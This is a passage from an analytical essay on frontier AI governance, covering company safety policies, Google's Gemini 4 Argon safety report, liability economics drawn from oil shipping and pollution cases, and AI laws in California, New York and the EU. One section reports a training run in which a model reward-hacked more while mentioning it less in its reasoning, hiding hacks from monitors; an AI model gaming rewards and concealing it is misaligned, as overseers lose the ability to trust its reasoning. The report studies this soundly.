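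An integrated firm could recreate some of these refusals internally. It could let the heads of its chip, cloud and model divisions each halt a training run, and require the board to give written reasons for overruling any of them. The three heads would be less independent than three companies, since they work for the same chief executive and probably own shares in the same company. But they could see the test results, which outside suppliers usually can't.

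### What the safety policies cover

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a paper by METR, lists twelve developers that have published frontier safety policies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A frontier safety policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. Nvidia is also on the list, but as a developer of AI models.

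Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out protocols for severe risks from the abilities of frontier models. The current version, 3.1, from April 2026, adds "tracked capability levels", at which Google starts to assess and reduce a risk before the model reaches a critical level, according to a newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It also raises the standard of security against misuse, with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies, reports that an internal governance body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) before Google can deploy a model broadly.

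Amazon and Microsoft published their policies in February 2025. Amazon promised not to deploy a frontier model that crossed its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, and left the decision to its senior leadership. Microsoft promised to pause development as well as deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, and gave the final decision on deployment to executive officers or their delegates.

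| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | 3.1, April 2026 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Layers covered | Training and deployment of its own models | Training and deployment of its own models | Training and deployment of its own models |
| Who approves deployment | An internal governance body | Senior leadership | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Main commitment | No broad deployment without an approved safety case | No deployment above a threshold without safeguards | A pause in development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate |
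| Outside veto | None | None | None |

Management at each company can stop a training run at any time. The policies matter because they may require it to, and Microsoft's promise is the clearest of the three on this point. Google's first framework, in May 2024, was looser. If a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google would either pause further development or deployment, or add protocols such as more precise tests.

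None of the policies deals much with its owner's role as a supplier of chips and computing. Each covers the company's own models, so Anthropic's training runs on TPUs fall outside Google's framework, and the OpenAI models that Amazon sells through Bedrock fall outside Amazon's. Their developers' policies cover those models. An integrated firm could also use its control of the hardware to enforce its rules on its own models. For example, Google could require the team that allocates TPUs to see a signed approval before it gives Gemini's developers a very large cluster. That rule would be harder to ignore than one that relies on the developers to stop themselves.

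Under these policies, outsiders can advise but can't stop anything, although a government might have legal powers to intervene. Google DeepMind involves external parties "where required or appropriate" to inform and guide its approach. Its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", according to a framework update described by Google DeepMind (2025). Google therefore decides which risks from its models are acceptable, although most of the people exposed to those risks don't work there.

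### Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses one of the company's newest models. Google defined the capability levels, described how someone might use the model to do harm, ran the main tests, decided whether Argon had reached the levels, and tested its own safeguards against misuse. The report covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google also considered whether the model might recognise a test or do badly on purpose.

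Google also brought in outside testers. The report's chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each include about a page on independent testing, while Google's own assessment of manipulation takes up around eleven pages. A single page could still outweigh the rest if an independent tester found a serious problem. But the assessments of loss of control have no separate section on independent testing, even though it might be most useful there because much of the evidence comes from inside the company. For example, Google found that AI was automating parts of its AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process, which outsiders can hardly check without watching Google's researchers work.

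A company that judges its own model may still publish awkward results. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report about a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Google looked at the effect on reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. During training, the model used 61% fewer words associated with reward hacking, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of it. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

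This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. Google deserves credit for reporting it, since outsiders would probably never have found out otherwise. Developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing, and training can make that reasoning less revealing without making the model behave better. Outsiders have to take a lot on trust, because only the company knows for certain which of its models it has trained this way.

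The company also chooses when to report. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describe how Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. An expert on AI governance called the report "meager". The Argon report is evidently much fuller, but even a good report can't affect the decision to release a model if it comes out after that decision.

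Like integrated firms, OpenAI and Anthropic set their own thresholds and decide whether their models have crossed them. Their cloud suppliers have done little to check them so far, but could demand test results and suspend computing for a lab that ignored the demand. No outside cloud company can do this to Google when it trains Gemini on its own TPUs in its own data centres.

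## How liability affects the choice between integrating and contracting out

Outsiders who can't veto a model can still sue over the harm it causes. Liability gives a firm a reason to be careful, but also a reason to shift that liability to another company. If the law held integrated firms more responsible than separate suppliers, they might split up, and the dangerous work could end up with companies that have less money and take less care.

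Oil companies and chemical manufacturers have faced a similar choice for decades, and economists have studied what they did.

### A supplier that cannot pay

A judgment-proof firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. If a company worth $5 million does $50 million of harm, its victims are left at least $45 million short. The company also had little reason to spend money on preventing most of that harm, since it could never lose more than $5 million. This is the judgment-proof problem, and a rich company can exploit it by paying a poor one to do its risky work. Many lawyers and economists have expected higher damages to make the problem worse, because larger awards give rich companies more reason to contract that work out.

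Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, uses an example to show that higher damages can have the opposite effect. A company can do a risky job itself or pay a supplier to do it. The job is worth 100 if there is no accident and nothing if there is one. Careless work costs 2 and has a 2% chance of an accident, while careful work costs 10 and has a 1% chance. An accident does 1,000 of damage, which the company could pay in full, but the supplier has only 500.

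If the company does the job itself, its expected profit is the expected value of the job, minus the cost of the work, minus the expected damages:

- careless: 98 − 2 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 76
- careful: 99 − 10 − (0.01 × 1,000) = 79

So the company would work carefully if it did the job itself. The supplier would pay only about half of any damages, which makes the two companies' joint profit 86 if the supplier is careless and 84 if it is careful. The company therefore contracts the job out, the supplier is careless, and the chance of an accident doubles. The two companies together gain 7, while the people at risk bear an expected 10 in uncompensated harm.

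Now suppose there is some chance, q, that a court imposes a form of vicarious liability and makes the company pay whatever the supplier can't. The joint profit with a careless supplier falls to 86 − 10q, because there is a 2% chance of an accident that leaves 500 unpaid. Contracting out then earns more than the 79 the company could earn by itself only if q is below 7/10.

When q is above 2/5, the company prefers a careful supplier, but it can't see how careful the supplier is. It could offer a payment for avoiding accidents, though the payment would have to be roughly 300, three times what the job is worth, because the extra care makes an accident only one percentage point less likely.

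If the damages double to 2,000, the threshold falls to 17/30, or about 0.57:

| | Damages of 1,000 | Damages of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit if the company does the job carefully | 79 | 69 |
| Joint profit if a careless supplier does it | 86 − 10q | 86 − 30q |
| Contracting out pays if q is below | 7/10 | 17/30 |

A company that puts q at 0.6 would contract the job out when damages are 1,000 and do it itself when they are 2,000.

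The example doesn't fully support Brooks's conclusion that larger damages reduce contracting out whenever there is any chance of vicarious liability. If q is 0.2, larger damages make contracting out more attractive: the companies gain 5 from it when damages are 1,000 and 11 when they are 2,000. With these numbers the threshold also never falls below 1/2, however large the damages become, because a careless supplier doubles the chance of an accident. When damages are enormous, contracting out is therefore profitable only if the company expects to escape liability about half the time or more. A legislature that wants to discourage contracting out may achieve more by raising q than by raising damages.

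### Did higher liability break companies up?

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers that take years to show, such as workplace exposure that leads to disease. The delay gives a small company time to pay out its profits and close before anybody sues. They analysed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980. Brooks quotes their conclusion that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. He also cites James Rebitzer's finding that big petrochemical companies commonly left the training and supervision of some workers to contractors, although the companies were often better placed to do it themselves.

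But new small companies can also appear without big ones splitting up. *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules* (Hamilton, 1998) models an industry in which every firm can pay all its damages, so none gains by splitting. Liability can still attract new firms. If it adds more to the cost of producing one more unit than to the average cost, existing firms shrink, and newcomers may supply what they no longer make. In one of Hamilton's examples, a fourfold rise in the part of the damages that grows with output would halve the size of each firm. A rise in the number of small firms is therefore weak evidence that big ones were trying to avoid liability, though Hamilton's model doesn't show that they weren't.

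Oil shipping is a more direct test, because official records show who carried the oil. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude off Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 increased federal liability and let states impose more. All 23 coastal states did, and 20 set no limit on what a company might have to pay. The industry predicted that responsible companies would stop carrying oil in American waters and leave the business to owners who had old ships and nothing to lose.

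Brooks obtained figures from the US Army Corps of Engineers on crude oil that ships and barges carried between American ports. He separated out the "majors", roughly the 20 largest oil companies:

| Year | All crude carried by water (million tons) | Carried by the majors (million tons) | Majors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 178.4 | 48.7 | 27.3% |
| 1989 | 181.8 | 52.4 | 28.8% |
| 1990 | 176.2 | 109.5 | 62.2% |
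| 1993 | 147.5 | 99.4 | 67.4% |
| 1996 | 128.1 | 85.5 | 66.7% |

Between 1989 and 1990 the majors increased the crude they carried by tanker in the United States by 114%, the opposite of what the industry had predicted. Brooks compared this with the majors' shipping in the United Kingdom, where the law had been similar and did not change in 1990. The increase there was only 12% and disappeared within a year. Pipelines and railways carried about as much as before, so a shift between tankers and other transport doesn't explain the change.

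Brooks thinks the oil majors found liability hard to shift. Florida, for instance, made the owner of the cargo liable as well as the owner of the ship. One entrepreneur offered to buy refiners' oil, own it during the voyage and return it on arrival, for 10 cents a barrel. But a New York court held a broker liable for a spill of oil it had neither owned nor delivered, because otherwise companies could avoid the law too easily. The majors also risked their reputations. Chevron told Brooks that managing its own shipping was the best way to reduce its risk.

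There are some reasons for caution. The majors' share of the oil more than doubled in a single year, while their share of the American tanker fleet stayed at about 30%. They may have hired ships, but a change in whom the records listed as a ship's operator would produce the same figures. Their share of the fleet reached 42% by 1996, but only because independent owners cut capacity faster than the majors did. Brooks also admits that he can't separate the effect of larger damages from that of wider vicarious liability, because both increased at once. Tanker and barge spills fell from 704 in 1989 to 435 in 1996, but the 1990 law also tightened safety rules, so liability may not explain the whole drop.

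The most important doubt is about what counts as a major oil company, because Brooks counted the majors' subsidiaries as part of them. After 1990 many majors moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often under names that hid the connection. Texaco took its name off 31 tankers, and Exxon's shipping business became SeaRiver, though Exxon denied that it was trying to avoid liability. Ashland, Marathon and Amoco sold some or all of their shipping businesses. So the companies that integrated shipping more closely by Brooks's measure were often putting a legal barrier between it and the rest of their assets.

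### Subsidiaries and sold factories

A parent company usually doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested whether this protection makes subsidiaries less careful. They used the US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*, about who must pay to clean up toxic sites.

Akey and Appel describe three rules that federal courts followed before *Bestfoods*. In some parts of the country, a parent was liable if it had the authority to control its subsidiary. In others, it was liable only if it actually exercised control, for example by taking part in day-to-day operations. Elsewhere, the victims had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, perhaps by using the subsidiary to defraud creditors. The Supreme Court rejected the first two. After *Bestfoods*, a parent could appoint a subsidiary's directors,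 approve its budget and set its general policies without becoming liable. It was liable only if it had abused the corporate form or had itself run the polluting site.

The decision thus gave new protection to parents in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups before and after the decision, a method called difference-in-differences. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies, and they compared factories with the same parent or the same chemicals to rule out other explanations as far as possible. In the five years after the decision, factories whose parents had gained protection put 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also made 15–17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. They didn't produce more or employ more people, so the extra pollution came from less care. The effect was concentrated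 in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, as one would expect from the judgment-proof problem.

This is good evidence that the line between a parent and its subsidiary can affect behaviour even when nothing else changes. In the case where Google spins off its chip division overnight, moral responsibility seemed to depend on control, knowledge and purpose rather than ownership. After *Bestfoods*, the same owners controlled the factories, but the factories polluted more because the ruling had changed who would pay. An increase of 5–9% is fairly small, though, and most of these companies presumably kept many of their precautions.

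Selling the dirty business altogether is a more drastic step. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that companies under environmental pressure sell polluting factories, and that the factories don't become cleaner. Their early draft covers 719 such deals between 2000 and 2020. An environmental scandal or similar incident nearly doubled a company's chance of selling a polluting plant, from a low base, but had no effect on sales of clean assets. When they compared the sold plants in the draft with similar plants that stayed with their owners, they found no difference in how total pollution changed.

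The sellers' costs from environmental enforcement, including fines and clean-up, fell by more than 70%, and their environmental ratings improved. Yet many kept business ties to the plants, because the buyers tended to be their suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, and often did more business with the sellers afterwards. The early draft also reported that pollution per employee rose by 11–14% at the sold plants, but a later draft by Duchin and colleagues says only that pollution did not fall by either measure.

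These sales resemble Merck's sale of its cancer drugs to Ovation. The seller keeps much of the benefit, while the buyer does the unpopular thing and takes most of the blame. The study shows that regulators and rating agencies rewarded companies for passing a problem to somebody else, though it doesn't show that selling made the plants more dangerous overall.

### Which companies the AI laws reach

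Three American states and the European Union have laws on frontier AI, and all of them focus on the company that develops the model.

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, large developers in California must publish a safety framework and keep reporting on their models. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

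New York's version is the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed amendments to it in March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York and California use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include breaking the developer's own published framework.

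Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect. It will require independent audits of large frontier developers every year from 2028, the same law firm reported in July 2026.

New York and California both place the duties on companies that train frontier models, not on those that supply chips or computing. But the duties can still affect an integrated firm's chip and cloud divisions. For example, both states require a developer's framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft, and Google keeps Gemini's weights in its own data centres. A lab that rents computing has the same duty, but its weights sit on the machines of a cloud company that is bound only by its contract with the lab and any general law that applies.

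If the firm moved its lab into a subsidiary, the subsidiary would have the duties and would still count as a large developer because of the parent's revenue. Amazon, by contrast, does not control its partner Anthropic, because its stake is non-voting, so the duties for Anthropic's models fall on Anthropic alone. New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so a prosecutor might argue that a hyperscaler and a lab that trained a model together were such a group. It is far from clear that a court would agree if the hyperscaler had only supplied the computing.

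New York also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A private company has to list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, but a publicly traded one has to list only owners of 50% or more. Anthropic no longer has to list Amazon and Google now that its shares trade publicly.

One clause of the New York law protects something very like the intermediary excuse by leaving large developers free to argue that another person, entity or factor is responsible for a harm. A lab could blame its cloud company or the person who misused its model. An integrated firm could blame only the person who misused the model. The law also gives victims no new right to sue, so they would have to rely on older rules about negligence and defective products, which it leaves in place.

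The European Union's AI Act calls developers "providers" and users "deployers", and gives duties to both, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce systemic risks. Supplying the chips or the computing doesn't by itself make a company either a provider or a deployer. The paper proposes that regulators should take more account of everyone who adds to a risk, in proportion to their knowledge, control and ability to prevent it. (Microsoft funded the research, although this proposal could give companies like Microsoft more duties.)

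The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more likely to affect how companies divide up their work, because it deals with compensation. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even without negligence. As *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product, and whether it can go on learning after its sale. A manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party contributed to the damage, so a lab could not reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a malicious user.

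The Directive also applies to component makers if their component is defective and the manufacturer built it into the product. A TPU that corrupted a medical model's answers might qualify, but one that calculated correctly while training a model to help with a pathogen has no obvious defect, regardless of who owns it.

| Law | Integrated firm as developer | Its chips and cloud | If the lab is a subsidiary | If the lab is a partner |
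|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | No separate duties | Lab has the duties; the group's revenue counts | Lab alone has the duties |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with faster incident reports and disclosure of owners | No separate duties | Same as California | Lab alone, unless it and its backer count as one "person" |
| EU AI Act | Duties of a provider | None just for supplying them | Usually the company that markets the model | Lab, and possibly a backer that substantially modifies the system |
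| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable for defective software | Liable for a defective component | Manufacturer is liable | Manufacturer is liable |

The state laws give an integrated firm almost no reason to split up. Selling the chip division would not remove any of its duties, and a fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the cost of reorganising Google. Any real pressure would come from lawsuits for damages. In November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes the case as a test of what safeguards developers must have. If the state wins, other developers will know more about what they might have to pay for.

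### Which part would a firm split off?

Oil companies considered getting rid of their tankers because of the risk of oil spills. In AI, the corresponding risk comes mainly from training and releasing the model. If Google sold its TPU division, it would still develop Gemini and be liable for it. The sale would protect only the chip business, which faces little liability now.

To avoid liability for Gemini, Google would have to move Google DeepMind into a company with few assets, then continue to supply it and profit from it. That company would look much like a partner lab. There is no evidence that Amazon or Microsoft backed outside labs for this reason, and they had obvious commercial motives. But if courts began to award very large damages against developers, a hyperscaler would have one more reason to back another company's model instead of building its own.

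Today's leading labs are much better funded than the contractors in Brooks's example. At its IPO price, Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars. That figure overstates what Anthropic could pay, because its shares would fall sharply after a disaster and much of its income is already committed to suppliers. Still, it could probably compensate the victims of a serious accident, and it has a great deal to lose.

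In Brooks's terms, the choice would depend on q, the chance that a court makes the hyperscaler pay what the lab cannot. That chance is probably low now. Brooks explains that American companies usually aren't liable for harm caused by their independent contractors unless the work is inherently dangerous, the company keeps control of it or the contractor is incompetent. A partner lab isn't even a contractor in the ordinary sense, because the hyperscaler works for the lab, supplying its computing.

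The exception for control could also reward backers for staying ignorant. In one case that Brooks cites, an injured person sued Standard Oil over the negligence of independent contractors. The court found enough evidence of control for the claim to go ahead, largely because Standard Oil had given the contractors safety manuals. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that demanded a lab's test results and told it how to fix its safeguards might become more liable than one that asked no questions. To avoid this, the law would have to count the control that a backer could easily have acquired, as with moral duties.

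Lawmakers could instead make backers pay even if they have no control. The 2008 *Apex Oil* ruling in the United States did something similar to lenders by making certain clean-up duties harder to escape through bankruptcy, which would leave less money for creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that the ruling made borrowing more expensive for financially troubled companies that released the chemicals concerned, and that those companies then polluted less. Lenders can evidently make a borrower more careful without running its factories. The effect might be weaker on frontier labs, which are not close to bankruptcy. A possible drawback is that a careful lab that couldn't raise money elsewhere might have to sell itself to a hyperscaler.

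Holding integrated firms more responsible would not necessarily lead them to split up. An integrated firm would gain little by moving its lab into a separate company if the law also held the lab's funders and suppliers liable. If only the developer were liable, the firm could keep most of the profits and leave the lab with the liability, but it would have to weigh that against what it lost by splitting, including early knowledge of what its models will need from its chips.

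### Harm that no firm could pay for

After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon agreed to restore the environment at a cost of about $2 billion and paid more than $300 million in private settlements, and it was rich enough to cover both. An integrated firm could likewise pay for a disaster that barely passed the billion-dollar threshold in the California and New York laws. For harm on that scale, the lessons from oil and pollution apply fairly well, and a rich developer has a strong financial reason to be careful.

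They apply much less well to a pandemic that kills millions. Brooks assumes that the company can pay for any accident and only the supplier can't. In a large enough disaster, both are judgment-proof. Suppose the company in his example has 2,000 and an accident would do 100,000 of damage. Because the company can't lose more than it has, it behaves as if the damage were 2,000. Spending another 50 to cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5% would prevent 500 of expected harm. But it would save the company only about 10, so the company wouldn't spend the money.

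The supplier, with 500, would save less than 3 by taking the same precaution. The richer company has more to lose, which is an argument for keeping dangerous work inside integrated firms, but neither company has nearly enough at stake.

This has happened with pollution, on a much smaller scale. Akey and Appel mention clean-up claims of $4.8 billion against Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. All three companies went bankrupt, and the government recovered only a fraction of each claim.

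Insurance would help only up to a point. The 1990 law raised the minimum sum that tanker operators had to show they could cover from $250,000 to $10 million, and most did so through mutual insurance clubs. Lawmakers could require the same of anyone training a frontier model. But insurers limit how much they will pay, and no insurer could cover the deaths of millions of people. Insurers would also find AI risk harder to price, because they can learn from hundreds of tanker spills a year but nobody has comparable records of AI catastrophes.

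The evidence on pollution also concerns harm that accumulates measurably. American factories report their toxic waste every year, so Akey and Appel could detect an increase of a few per cent. A lab that became 5–9% more careless might show no visible sign for years. A company that pollutes too much can also be sued and learn from the experience, but courts might not survive the worst kind of AI disaster.

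A penalty for skipping a precaution avoids some of these difficulties, because it doesn't have to match the harm. The company that would not spend 50 on safety needed an extra incentive of about 40. A fine of 40 would be enough if inspectors always noticed the missing precaution, and a fine of 80 would be enough if they noticed it half the time. A company with 2,000 could pay either fine, and so could a supplier with 500. New York's fines work this way, since the state can impose them before anyone is hurt. But a fine of $3 million would hardly deter a developer that expects to gain billions of dollars by releasing a model three months early. The developer also writes the framework it has to follow, so it can avoid even that fine by promising very little.
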